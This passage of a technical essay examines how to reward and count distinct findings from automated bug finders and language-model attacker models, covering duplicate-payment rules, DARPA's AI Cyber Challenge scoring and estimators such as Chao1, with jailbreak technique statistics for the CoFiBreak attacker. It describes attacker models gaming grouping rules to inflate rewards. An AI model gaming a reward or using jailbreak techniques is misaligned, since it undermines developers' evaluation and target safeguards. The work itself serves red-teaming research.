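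Pay that falls as 1/√n delays the search for new weaknesses much longer than pay that falls as 1/n. In the invented example from the first section, variants succeed in 80% of attempts and searches in 2%. With 1/√n, an attempt at the nth variant earns 0.80/√n on average and a search earns 0.02, so variants remain the better choice until the group has 1,600 findings. With 1/n, they remain the better choice only until it has 40.

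If the grouping wrongly splits A, the total doubles when only first finds are paid, but it nearly triples under the accuracy factor, because the split adds three payments and also turns three errors into correct submissions. The rule that is harshest on duplicates therefore also gives a finder the largest proportional gain for getting its variants placed in separate groups.

Now suppose the tool mistakenly puts C in A's group. If only first finds earn anything, C earns nothing. If pay falls as 1/√n, C still earns 0.30 as the eleventh finding in the group. Under the accuracy factor, submitting C lowers the total from 1.10 to 1.04, so the finder would earn more by not reporting a real discovery. A developer whose grouping tool often merges different weaknesses should therefore avoid penalising duplicates, and may want to pay a little for them.

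### Fitness sharing and visit counts

Shared credit comes from genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly copying and altering the best ones. The population tends to crowd around a single good solution. To prevent this, Goldberg and Richardson (1987) proposed *fitness sharing*, which divides each candidate's score by the number of candidates close to it:

shared score = score / sum of s(d) over all candidates

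where d is the distance to each candidate, including the candidate itself at distance zero. The function s(d) is 1 − (d/D)^a if d is less than a chosen radius D, and zero otherwise. An identical copy counts as 1, and if a is 1, a candidate half a radius away counts as one half. Ten identical variants would each keep a tenth of their score.

The population stops shifting when the shared scores are equal. If attacks on A score 0.9 and attacks on B score 0.6, a population of 100 settles at 60 attacks on A and 40 on B, since 0.9/60 equals 0.6/40. The number of prompts that could expose each weakness doesn't affect this split, provided that attacks on the same weakness lie very close together and attacks on different weaknesses lie more than D apart. A GFlowNet attacker uses a weakness more often if more prompts expose it. Sharing scores requires someone to choose D, which is as difficult as choosing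 the similarity threshold for a novelty bonus.

Splitting the reward among duplicates also suits training better than rewarding only the first find. An attacker model writes a batch of attacks at once, so none is really first. If one of ten near-identical attacks receives 1 and the others receive 0, training raises the probability of one wording and lowers that of nine others that work equally well. Giving each attack 0.1 has the same average effect on how often the model targets the weakness, without arbitrarily favoring one wording.

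The 1/√n rule resembles count-based exploration, a kind of curiosity bonus that shrinks each time an agent returns to the same situation. The bonus is commonly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits, because the uncertainty in an average of N observations shrinks as 1/√N.

That reasoning applies only partly to bug discovery. If an input crashes a program every time, one run shows that the weakness exists, and the tenth variant adds very little. Attacks on language models often work only some of the time, so further attempts help a developer estimate how serious a weakness is, though 1,600 would usually be far more than the developer needs.

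### When copies earn a larger share

Shared credit can reward duplicates if several finders compete. Suppose two finders each submit one finding that exposes A, so each earns half a payment. If one of them then submits eight more variants, it has nine of the ten findings and earns 0.9 of the payment, while the other's share drops to 0.1, even though the developer has learned nothing new.

The same thing happens with the Shapley value, a standard way to divide what several contributors earn together. It pays each contribution the amount it adds when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. If a set of findings is worth the number of distinct weaknesses it exposes, a finding of A adds 1 when it arrives before every other finding of A and 0 otherwise. With ten findings of A, each arrives before the other nine in one-tenth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.1.

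The calculation counts every submission as a separate contributor, so submitting copies increases a finder's share. A developer could instead count each finder as one contributor. The two finders would then each earn half, however many variants they submitted, but a finder could get around this by opening several accounts or presenting itself as several agents.

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) dealt with this problem in *A Marketplace for Data*, which designs a market where sellers supply data for training prediction models. Copying data costs almost nothing, so a seller could offer the same data several times to collect more of the payment. They call a payment rule robust to replication if a seller cannot gain by doing this. Their solution multiplies the Shapley value of each dataset by

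exp(−λ × total similarity to the other datasets)

If λ is log 2 and an exact copy has a similarity of 1, each other copy in the market halves the payment for a finding. The two finders with one finding each therefore earn 1/4 each, which is their Shapley value of 1/2 halved once. If one finder adds a copy, each of the three findings has a Shapley value of 1/3, which is halved twice to 1/12. The finder with two copies earns 1/6 in total, less than the 1/4 it earned with one.

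Under this protection, the two finders together earn only half of what A is worth, even though neither has copied anything. In the example with twelve findings, the ten variants of A would earn about 0.002 in total if the developer treated them as exact copies, so a finder that submitted them in good faith would lose almost all its reward for a real discovery. A finder could also use copies to hurt a rival. In the example with two finders, the finder that submits the extra copy loses 1/12, but the other finder loses 1/6.

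### The AI Cyber Challenge final

In the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams built systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. DARPA scored each team separately, so if three teams found the same vulnerability, each could earn the full points for it rather than a share.

In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's final using the systems' code, the competition database and discussions with organisers and teams. They were well placed to do this but not independent, since they include some of the organisers and members of three finalist teams, including the winning team. The systems ran on their own for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The 48 scored challenges contained 63 vulnerabilities known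 to the organisers, who had planted most of them.

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a system earns up to 2 points for proving that it has found a vulnerability and up to 6 for a patch. The proof is an input that reliably crashes the program through one of the supplied harnesses. Both awards fall steadily over the time allowed for the challenge, to half their value at the deadline.

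The organisers decided which proofs were duplicates after the round. They combined crash-based grouping with grouping based on patches they had prepared in advance, presumably by checking which proofs each patch stopped. The patch-based grouping resembles the fix test. The organisers couldn't have prepared patches for bugs nobody knew about, so grouping those bugs probably depended more on the crashes.

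DARPA planned to let teams review the grouping methods before the competition, so a team could have tried to make proofs that fell into separate groups. DARPA also made exploiting the scoring method a ground for disqualification and reserved the right to audit submissions. A developer training an attacker model can't rely on such a prohibition, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. But preparing patches in advance could work in training if the developer plants the bugs.

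### Duplicate proofs

A team earns points only for the last proof it submits of each vulnerability. In a 12-hour challenge, a proof is worth 1.875 points after an hour and a half and 1.25 points after nine hours. If a team submits a proof at each of those times and both expose the same vulnerability, it earns 1.25 points. The later submission time alone lowers its score by 0.625 points.

This gives a team some reason to check for duplicates but not to be overcautious. If the second proof exposes a new vulnerability, the team gains 1.25 points, so it should submit the proof if the chance of that is greater than one in three. When the second proof is ready minutes after the first, even a very small chance is enough.

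Duplicate proofs don't affect a team's accuracy, as long as they reproduce the crash. Zhang and colleagues explain that a varied set of proofs helps test patches. DARPA's earlier *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) was stricter and counted duplicates as inaccurate submissions, much like the harshest of the five rules above but with a different formula.

The semifinal penalty was partly meant to stop teams from using the scoring server to extract information about the challenges. The server flagged duplicates immediately, so repeated submissions could reveal how the organisers had grouped the vulnerabilities. In the final, the grouping happened after the round, so systems could not learn from it. This probably made it safer to stop penalising duplicate proofs, although DARPA does not give it as a reason.

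### Duplicate patches

A patch earns points only if it passes the program's functionality tests and stops every known proof of at least one vulnerability, including proofs from other teams and the organisers. In an example from DARPA, three teams submit four proofs of the same vulnerability and the organisers add a fifth, so a patch for it has to stop all five crashes. The team that submitted two of the proofs earns points for only one, but both are used to test every team's patches.

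The rule uses near-duplicates as the first section describes, as additional tests of a repair. It may also encourage teams to look for unusual variants, because a variant that defeats a rival's weak patch lowers the rival's score. The program's developers would also benefit by learning that the patch was incomplete.

Mistakenly merging two vulnerabilities hurts a team more under this rule than under the payment for proofs. A correct patch for one vulnerability would fail on the proofs of the other, so the team would lose up to 6 points. If the patch repaired nothing else, it would also count as inaccurate.

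The organisers also penalise surplus patches. After the deadline, they choose which of a team's patches to score. They prefer patches that repair specific vulnerabilities, then look for the smallest set that repairs as many vulnerabilities as possible, and then favour later submissions. Any working patch they leave out counts as inaccurate. A patch that builds but fails the functionality tests is neutral, because developers normally revise patches after such failures.

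Proofs and patches get different treatment because a computer can run an extra proof as a test, but a maintainer has to read an extra patch and compare it with the others. DARPA says it wants to discourage duplicates where they would have negative value for users.

The rules also favour narrow repairs over broad ones, because a patch earns at most 6 points however many vulnerabilities it repairs. A challenge based on the network proxy shadowsocks-libev contained five overflows caused by the same mistake at different places in one large function. Some systems recognised the pattern and repaired all five in a single patch. That patch could earn 6 points, while five separate patches could earn 30, even though many maintainers would rather review one change.

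### The accuracy factor in practice

The final used the accuracy factor from the fifth rule, 1 − (1 − r)^4, but left duplicate proofs out of the calculation. The factor multiplied a team's total points on each challenge. It removes few points until accuracy is low. A team keeps 99.99% of its points at 90% accuracy, 93.75% at 50%, and 59% at 20%.

Suppose a team has earned 16 points by submitting proofs and patches for two vulnerabilities, all at full value. One surplus patch lowers its accuracy to 80% and its score by about 0.03 points. Ten surplus patches lower the score by about 4.2 points, more than 160 times as much. A speculative patch that could earn 6 points is therefore worth submitting even if it has only a 1% chance of working, but many failed patches would lower the score substantially. Zhang and colleagues say that the organisers wanted to leave room for experiments while discouraging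 spam.

Another rule directly rewarded teams for knowing which submissions belonged together. A team could bundle a proof with a patch to claim that both concerned the same vulnerability. A correct bundle earned half the combined value of the two, up to 4 points, and an incorrect one lost the same amount, so bundling was worthwhile only if the team was more than 50% sure of the match. Correctly linking the pair to a bug report from the organisers added up to 3 more points.

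Of the 99 bundles that counted, 91 were correct. Of the eight failures, seven had a patch that did not work, and only one paired a proof with a patch that didn't belong to it. The success rate is weaker evidence of skill at grouping than it appears, because most of the bundles joined a proof to the patch the system had written for it.

### How the teams handled duplicates

All seven systems removed duplicate proofs before submitting, using evidence such as call stacks, sanitizer reports and hashes of the input. Two, including one from the security company Theori, also used a language model to judge whether proofs had the same meaning. Theori (2025) describes grouping crashes first by stack hash and then by which existing patches stopped them. An agent then wrote a report on each remaining crash and tried to match it to a known vulnerability.

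Some systems discarded distinct vulnerabilities as duplicates. The five overflows in shadowsocks-libev were on different lines of the same function, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one vulnerability and withheld proofs that could have earned points. Since duplicate proofs carried no accuracy penalty, submitting one proof for each crashing line soon after finding it would have been a low-risk precaution.

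Four teams also worked out the smallest set of patches that would stop all the proofs they had found. Three updated the set whenever a new proof appeared, and the fourth did so every hour. One of the four, Shellphish, also waited at least an hour before submitting a patch, in case a later one made it unnecessary. In a 12-hour challenge, an hour's delay lowers a patch's score by 0.25 points. For the team with 16 points, that is more than it would lose by submitting two surplus patches but less than it would lose by submitting three, so waiting makes sense only if it prevents at least three.

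None of the teams used its patches to get past known bugs during the search. One harness for the PDF library PDFBox contained several bugs that made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a system had triggered a shallow bug, repeated hangs kept it from reaching others. Zhang and colleagues say the teams didn't try patching the program during the search because doing so was complex and risky.

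Team Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed. Under the rules, these proofs could together earn at most 2 points. If each had earned between 1 and 2 points, they would have been worth at least 1,200, about three times the winner's total score of 392.8. Lacrosse finished last with 9.6. The rule kept the repetition from affecting the ranking but did not stop it, because the system was not learning from its score while it ran.

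### The penalty that cost Theori second place

Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy factor, more than any other team. It finished third with 210.7 points, 8.7 behind Trail of Bits. Without the accuracy factor, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0.

The table compares all seven teams, with the share of points lost calculated from the score before the penalty.

| Team | Computed a minimal patch set | Made patches without a proof | Final score | Accuracy penalty | Share lost |
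|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Yes | No | 392.8 | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| Trail of Bits | Yes | No | 219.4 | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Theori | No | Yes | 210.7 | 16.3 | 7.2% |
| Fuzzing Brain | No | Yes | 153.7 | 13.5 | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | Yes | No | 135.9 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Yes | No | 105.0 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Lacrosse | No | Yes | 9.6 | 1.1 | 10.3% |

The teams that computed minimal patch sets lost at most 0.3% of their points, while the other three lost between 7% and 10%. The scores alone don't show whether surplus patches caused the difference, because those three teams were also the only ones that wrote patches for suspected bugs without having a proof. Some of those patches probably repaired nothing, which also counts as inaccurate.

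Zhang and colleagues report that only 31.7% of Theori's patches were accurate and that the invalid ones came in bursts on one or two challenges. They suspect that the system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Team Atlanta, whose system won, connects Theori's lower accuracy with the patches it submitted without proofs. Team Atlanta could have submitted such patches too, but decided against it after testing the idea.

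The patches without proofs may still have been a reasonable gamble. Team Atlanta says three of Theori's were correct. At 3 to 6 points each, they would have earned 9 to 18 points before the penalty, comparable to the 16.3 points Theori lost for inaccurate submissions of every kind.

Team Atlanta also gives Theori's overall accuracy as 44.4%, which corresponds to a factor of 0.9044. Applied to the whole score, that factor would have taken about 21.7 points from Theori. The actual penalty was smaller because the organisers calculated the factor separately for each challenge, so a burst of bad patches in one challenge did not reduce the points from the others. Applying the factor to the whole score would penalise such bursts differently and could change the ranking.

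### The diversity multiplier

DARPA originally planned to reward variety directly. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023) proposed multiplying a team's score by

1 + log(1 + F) / (2 × log(1 + T)) + log(1 + P) / (2 × log(1 + T))

where F is the number of weakness classes in which the team found a vulnerability, P is the number in which it patched one, and T is the total number of classes in the competition. The classes come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of types of software weakness. The multiplier is 1 for a team that finds nothing and 2 for a team that finds and patches at least one vulnerability in every class.

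If there are seven classes, a team that finds and patches a vulnerability in one class gets a multiplier of 1.33. The multiplier rises to 1.67 with three classes and 2 with all seven, so each further class adds less. The bonus can still be large because it applies to the whole score. For a team with 100 points before the multiplier, going from one class to two adds about 19.5 points, not counting the points for the new vulnerability itself.

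The semifinal rules kept the multiplier, but the scoring formula for the final omits it. DARPA doesn't explain why. The semifinal rules listed finding a broad range of weakness classes as one of the abilities they aimed to reward, but the rules for the final don't list it. The final added up separate scores for each challenge, and many challenges contained only one or two known vulnerabilities, so a measure of variety across the whole competition would have fitted the new formula less well.

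The semifinal also gave fewer points for each additional vulnerability a team found, even if all of them were distinct. Points for discoveries grew only with the logarithm of the number found, while points for patches grew in proportion to the number patched, which pushed teams towards patching. In a DARPA example with a maximum of 50 points, a team that found every vulnerability and patched none would score at most 16.6.

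Each team could already score only once per vulnerability, so neither measure was needed to stop duplicates from earning points. The multiplier encouraged teams to look for different classes of bug. It counted classes, not individual bugs, so ten separate overflows of the same class raised it no more than one did, although each might have needed its own repair.

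## Counting distinct findings fairly

Any rule that rewards distinct findings relies on a count of groups, as does any claim that one finder is better than another. The raw count is a poor basis for either. It grows with effort, so a finder that runs for a week will usually beat an equally good one that runs for a day. It also depends on the grouping rule: the cxxfilt crashes formed nine groups under one rule and more than 57,000 under another. And it leaves out whatever the finder hasn't reached, so five groups could mean the search is nearly complete or has barely begun.

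Ecologists face the same difficulties when they catch insects in a forest to estimate how many species live there. Most of the tools below come from ecology.

### Two finders compared

Suppose finder A has 100 successful findings in groups of 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1, while finder B has 40 in groups of 10, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Their raw group counts are almost equal, with five for A and six for B.

*Rarefaction* estimates how many groups a finder would have found with fewer successes. If a finder has n successes, of which n_i belong to group i, then a random selection of m successes contains on average

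sum over all groups of [1 − C(n − n_i, m) / C(n, m)]

groups. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the probability that the selection misses the group entirely.

We can compare A with B by setting m to 40. A's largest group is certain to appear, because only ten successes lie outside it. The group of five appears with probability 0.93, the group of three with probability 0.79, and each group of one with probability 0.40. A therefore has about 3.5 groups on average, compared with B's six. With ten successes from each, A averages 1.9 groups and B averages 4.8.

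The *effective number of groups* measures how evenly the successes are spread:

1 / sum of p_i²

where p_i is group i's share of the successes. The sum is the probability that two successes, each drawn at random from the full set, belong to the same group. Six groups of equal size would give an effective number of six. A's squared shares add up to 0.8136, so its effective number is 1.23. B's add up to 0.2, which gives 5.0.

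Neither measure estimates what remains unfound. The *Good–Turing estimate* does this with f1, the number of groups that contain exactly one finding:

probability that the next success belongs to a new group = f1 / n

This is because a success removed at random belongs to a group that the rest don't contain only if it was alone in its group, which happens with probability f1/n. The estimate is 2% for A and zero for B. Statisticians call the probability being estimated the unseen mass.

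*Chao1* estimates the total number of groups, including those not yet found. If S is the number found and f2 is the number of groups with exactly two findings, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f1² / (2 × f2)

or, if f2 is zero,

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f1 × (f1 − 1) / 2

A has two single findings and no pairs, so its estimate is 5 + 0.99, or about six. B has no single findings, so its estimate stays at six.

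| Measure | Finder A | Finder B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 40 |
| Groups found | 5 | 6 |
| Groups expected in 40 successes | 3.5 | 6 |
| Groups expected in 10 successes | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Effective number of groups | 1.23 | 5.0 |
| Estimated probability that the next success is new | 2% | 0% |
| Estimated total number of groups | 6.0 | 6.0 |

B may have more to find despite its zero, because a weakness that accounted for 1% of its successes would be absent from a sample of 40 about two times in three. The finders could also reach different sets of six weaknesses, even though their totals in the last row are equal.

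The effective number describes how repetitive a finder is, so a developer should not use it to measure what the finder has discovered. If B submitted another 900 variants from one of its largest groups, its effective number would fall from 5.0 to 1.07, although it would still have exposed six weaknesses.

Rarefying to equal successes also ignores failed attempts. Suppose A made 125 attempts to get its 100 successes and B made 2,000 to get its 40. In 125 attempts, B would average 2.5 successes, which could expose two or three weaknesses, while A exposed five. A developer with a small budget would do better with A.

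### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these estimators to fuzzing. It treats each input as a captured animal and each program behaviour, such as a path or a type of crash, as a species. Its main hypothesis is that the rare behaviours already seen contain almost all the available information about those still unseen. Many behaviours that have occurred only once suggest that there are more to find, whereas a behaviour that has occurred a million times reveals little about what remains.

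Böhme gives the example of running AFL on an image library for a week. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path is 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. No input had crashed the program, so this is also an upper limit on the estimated chance that the next input would expose a detectable bug.

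Chao1 was less steady in this example. Böhme's counts give an estimated total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the second estimate was certainly too low. The first was probably too high, even though Chao1 is supposed to give a lower limit on the total.

In a larger test, Böhme ran AFL ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours per run. For four programs, the estimated total came within 10% of the 100-hour estimate during the first 12 hours, and the other two needed 48 hours. Because that benchmark was itself an estimate, the test mainly shows that the estimates stabilized. They may have stabilized too low for the XML library libxml2, where the average number of paths rose from 7,656 after 100 hours to 10,846 after 800.

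These estimates also apply only to what the finder can produce. A fuzzer that never makes files larger than a megabyte provides no evidence about bugs that need larger ones. Similarly, an attacker model that has learned only fictional framings can have an unseen mass near zero while the target is still vulnerable to ciphers.

### Finders that adapt

All these formulas except the effective number assume that successes are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. An adaptive finder breaks this assumption because it uses its earlier finds to decide what to try next.

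Suppose a finder makes nine variants of every new weakness before it searches again. After 100 successes, it has ten groups of ten. No group has only one member, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero and Chao1 gives a total of ten, even if every search so far has led to a new weakness. Now suppose the finder discards anything that resembles an earlier find and submits ten findings with ten different causes. Every group has one member, so the Good–Turing estimate is 100% and Chao1 gives a total of 50.5. The two finders could have searched the same target equally well, and their estimates would still differ because they treated duplicates differently.

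Payment rules can cause this difference because they determine whether duplicates are worth submitting, so estimates from finders paid under different rules are hard to compare.

Fuzzers such as AFL adapt too. Böhme acknowledged the problem and found that it mattered most early in a run. However, the later *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't adapt substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the fuzzer does. The chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer saves better starting points, so an engineer who trusted the estimate might stop far too early. Reaching the intended level of risk could take orders of magnitude longer.

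Estimates of the total have a similar fault. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. For 31 of the programs, coverage plotted against the logarithm of time showed no visible sign of levelling off. The paper also tested seven estimators of the total. When the true total was unknown, all seven predicted limits that further fuzzing could exceed.

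Errors in the other direction arise when one input reveals several new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run enters a long, previously unseen part of a program. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the Good–Turing formula gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one block seen exactly once. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%.

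This correction also suits attacks on language models when a judge gives one conversation several technique labels. If five labels first appear in the same conversation, the ordinary formula counts them as five single findings, even though they come from only one successful attack.

On eight programs, with a fuzzer that didn't adapt, the correction reduced the typical error to about a fifth of Good–Turing's. With adaptive fuzzing, one existing estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average and another was too high by a factor of about 70. Lee and Böhme's improved version of the second was still too high by a factor of about 33.

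All these tests measured code coverage in fuzzing, so they don't show how large the errors would be for attacks on language models. An attacker in training may break the assumption even more. In one of Tava's runs, one opening came to dominate the attacks, so successes from the start and end of training came from very different distributions.

A tester can avoid much of this problem by stopping training, then drawing a fresh set of attacks from the fixed attacker without telling it which ones succeed. The successes then fit the formulas much better. But the estimate describes only that version of the attacker, which may have lost techniques it used earlier.

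Another approach is to count runs. If a tester starts the same finder ten times from the same state, the runs are independent even though the attempts within each run are not. Chao2, a version of Chao1 for this kind of data, replaces n with the number of runs. It also redefines f1 and f2 as the numbers of weaknesses that appeared in exactly one run and exactly two runs. If ten runs find 12 weaknesses between them, with four in only one run and two in exactly two, the estimated total is

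12 + (9/10) × 4² / (2 × 2) = 15.6

This total covers what the tester would find by repeating runs of that length many times. A longer run might adapt further and reach weaknesses that no shorter run could.

A study plan by Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, proposes checking such estimates by changing the unit of counting. Earlier fuzzing studies recorded coverage in 15-minute intervals, but that length was arbitrary, so 60-minute intervals should give about the same total. A large difference would suggest that the estimate is unreliable, while agreement would be weaker evidence because both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

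### How grouping errors change the estimates

Good–Turing and Chao1 depend on the smallest groups, where grouping errors also have the greatest effect. Suppose a tool mistakenly puts ten variants from finder A's group of 90 in separate groups of their own. A now appears to have 15 groups, 12 of them with a single finding. The estimated chance that A's next success is new rises from 2% to 12%, and Chao1's estimate of the total number of groups rises from 6 to about 80.

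The ten errors also distort rarefaction. They would give A about 7.5 groups in 40 successes, more than B's six, so the worse finder would look better. The effective number rises only from 1.23 to 1.55, because the squared shares of tiny groups add almost nothing.

Merging distorts the estimates in the other direction. If the tool wrongly puts A's two single findings into the largest group, A is left with three groups. Those two mistakes in 100 findings halve its estimated total to three and reduce its estimated unseen mass to zero.

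People should therefore check every single finding, and ideally every pair, before anyone relies on an estimate of what remains. For finder A, that means checking only two findings. Automatically grouping thousands of crashes could leave hundreds to check, and researchers would then have to check a random sample and give a range for the total.

### Rarefied strategy counts for CoFiBreak

Song and colleagues used rarefaction to compare their attacker with five others on HarmBench requests. They labelled each successful conversation with entries from the 397-entry list, counting each entry at most once per conversation. They then added each attacker's successes one at a time in random order, counted the distinct entries at each step, and averaged the counts over 80 such orders.

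The strongest competing method, SEMA, had no diversity bonus. At an equal number of successes, CoFiBreak's attacker used more distinct entries than SEMA's on all three target models.

| Target | CoFiBreak's count relative to SEMA's |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 times |

The rarefied comparison is better evidence of variety than a raw total. On all three targets, CoFiBreak's attacker succeeded on more of the HarmBench requests than SEMA did when each had ten attempts, so some of its lead in a raw total could have come from having more successes to label.

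The comparison still depends heavily on the labels. One conversation can contain several entries, so an attacker that uses more techniques in each conversation gets a higher count from the same number of successes. Song and colleagues also used all 397 entries, including those that describe topics, without merging similar ones. Using 80 random orders removes the effect of which success happens to come first, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained the attacker again.

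The labels were also very unevenly spread. In the successful attacks that Song and colleagues examined, the ten most common entries made up 47% to 55% of all labels, depending on the target. If ten entries make up a share s of the labels, the effective number can't exceed 10/s², which is about 45 when s is 0.47 and 33 when s is 0.55. Rare entries could lengthen the list of strategies found, but they can't raise the effective number above that limit.

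The most common entry differed between targets. GPT-5-mini failed most often against fictional contexts, while the other two models failed most often against requests for step-by-step instructions. A count pooled across targets would hide this difference, so testers should report the groups for each target separately.

### Totals of vulnerabilities found by AI

A published count of findings can be taken at any stage from a tool's first output to a finished repair. The table follows a hypothetical search through six stages.

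| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw findings | 1,000 |
| Findings that someone could reproduce | 400 |
| Groups after deduplication | 80 |
| Groups that the maintainers didn't already know about | 60 |
| Groups that the maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities | 45 |
| Vulnerabilities repaired so far | 30 |

A company could truthfully say this search produced 1,000 findings or 45 confirmed vulnerabilities, but only the second number is close to a count of distinct findings.

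Figures published in 2026 cannot serve as benchmarks for one another because they come from different stages of bug handling. The 99 reports from GitHub and Microsoft's pilot had already been checked, OpenSSL's monthly figure covers everything that reached its security inbox, and the Linux kernel bugs that Bai and colleagues studied all had fixes.

The difference between the third and fourth rows matters most to maintainers. A finder can remove every duplicate from its own output and still report bugs that someone else has already reported. Torvalds's complaint about the Linux kernel was about this kind of duplication. Similarly, the agent discussed earlier found a V8 bug just after V8's own fuzzers did. Its developers could fairly count the bug as a find, but it didn't add to V8's list of known bugs.

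Adding up several companies' totals counts shared bugs more than once. If one company has 45 confirmed vulnerabilities in a project, another has 50, and 20 are on both lists, together they have found 75. The overlap can also be used to estimate how many bugs the project has in total, a method ecologists use. The second company found 20 of the first company's 45 bugs. If the two searches were independent and every bug was equally easy to find, it would have found about the same fraction of all the bugs. The estimated total is therefore 50 / (20/45), or about 113.

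Companies that use similar models tend to find the same bugs, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. The estimate is still more informative than either company's count alone, but calculating it requires both companies to publish identifiers for their bugs, such as CVE numbers, once disclosure is safe.

Discarding duplicates also discards the information needed to estimate how many weaknesses remain unfound. Suppose all 99 reports in the pilot described different weaknesses, and someone applied Chao1 to that list. Every group would have one member, so the formula would estimate a total of 4,901. That estimate would be meaningless because the earlier sorting had removed the repeats. An organisation that wants a usable estimate should record how many raw findings fell into each group before it deletes the duplicates.

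Confirmation takes time, so a total also depends on when it was counted. Stenberg estimates that assessing one report takes hours to days, so a large batch could wait for weeks. Unreviewed reports are neither confirmed nor false, so a fair account would list them as pending and leave them out of the confirmation rate. If maintainers have reviewed 50 of the 60 new groups in the table and confirmed 45, the rate is 90%, not 75%, with ten groups pending.

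### What a fair report states

The first item is the budget, which should include the number of attempts, the running time, the computing cost and any human work, because each can explain a higher total. Song and colleagues report that their attacker writes an attack in 0.05 seconds, while X-Teaming, a rival that calls language models repeatedly, takes 7.62 seconds. A comparison at an equal number of successes leaves out this difference. The 0.05 seconds also excludes training, which cost about $24 in fees for the judge and embedding models, plus the computing.

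The budget should also describe what the finder started with. Klees and colleagues found that AFLFast produced more than 1,000 crashing inputs for the program nm when it started with an empty file, but only 24 when it started with a small valid one. AFL produced 23 from the same valid file, so the apparent difference between the two fuzzers depended on the starting file. For an attacker model, the equivalent is the list of requests, any example attacks, and the version of the target.

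The report should then state a grouping rule that someone else could apply. "Unique crashes" is too vague, but "the same error type and the same top three function names, after removing sanitizer frames" is specific enough. For attacks on language models, the rule should name the list of techniques or the embedding model, the similarity threshold and the judge. If the developer used a version of the fix test, the report should describe the repair.

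A counting rule also needs an error rate, measured on findings whose causes people have established. The report should give overcounting and undercounting separately because they can cancel out in the total. The labelled sample should include findings from small groups. If someone picked 20 of finder A's 100 successes at random, about 18 would come from the largest group, and any finding that was the only one in its group would have an 80% chance of being left out.

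It would be risky to correct the total using this error rate, for example by dividing GPTrace's next count by 1.5 because it made 75 groups for 50 bugs. Grouping errors often come from a few unusual bugs, as most of Crashwalk's did. Reporting a range based on several labelled programs would be more honest than reporting a single corrected number.

The report should also give the size of every group. With the list 90, 5, 3, 1, 1, a reader can calculate all the measures in this section, test what happens if two groups merge, and choose a different number of successes for the comparison, none of which is possible with only the number of groups, five. If one finding can belong to several groups, the report should instead provide a table of findings and their labels, because group sizes don't show which labels occurred together.

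Finally, the report should show how much the results vary between runs. In an example from Klees and colleagues, one AFL run on nm found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs of each, the median was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so comparing only those two runs would have led to picking the wrong fuzzer. Nearly three-fifths of the 32 fuzzing papers they surveyed appeared to compare single runs.

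Run length can also reverse a result. In another comparison on nm, AFL was significantly ahead after six hours and behind after 24. Plotting distinct findings against time, with the range across runs at each point, would show both the reversal and the uncertainty. For attacker models, each run should include its own training, because sampling more attacks from one trained attacker can't show whether another training run would have led to a different technique.
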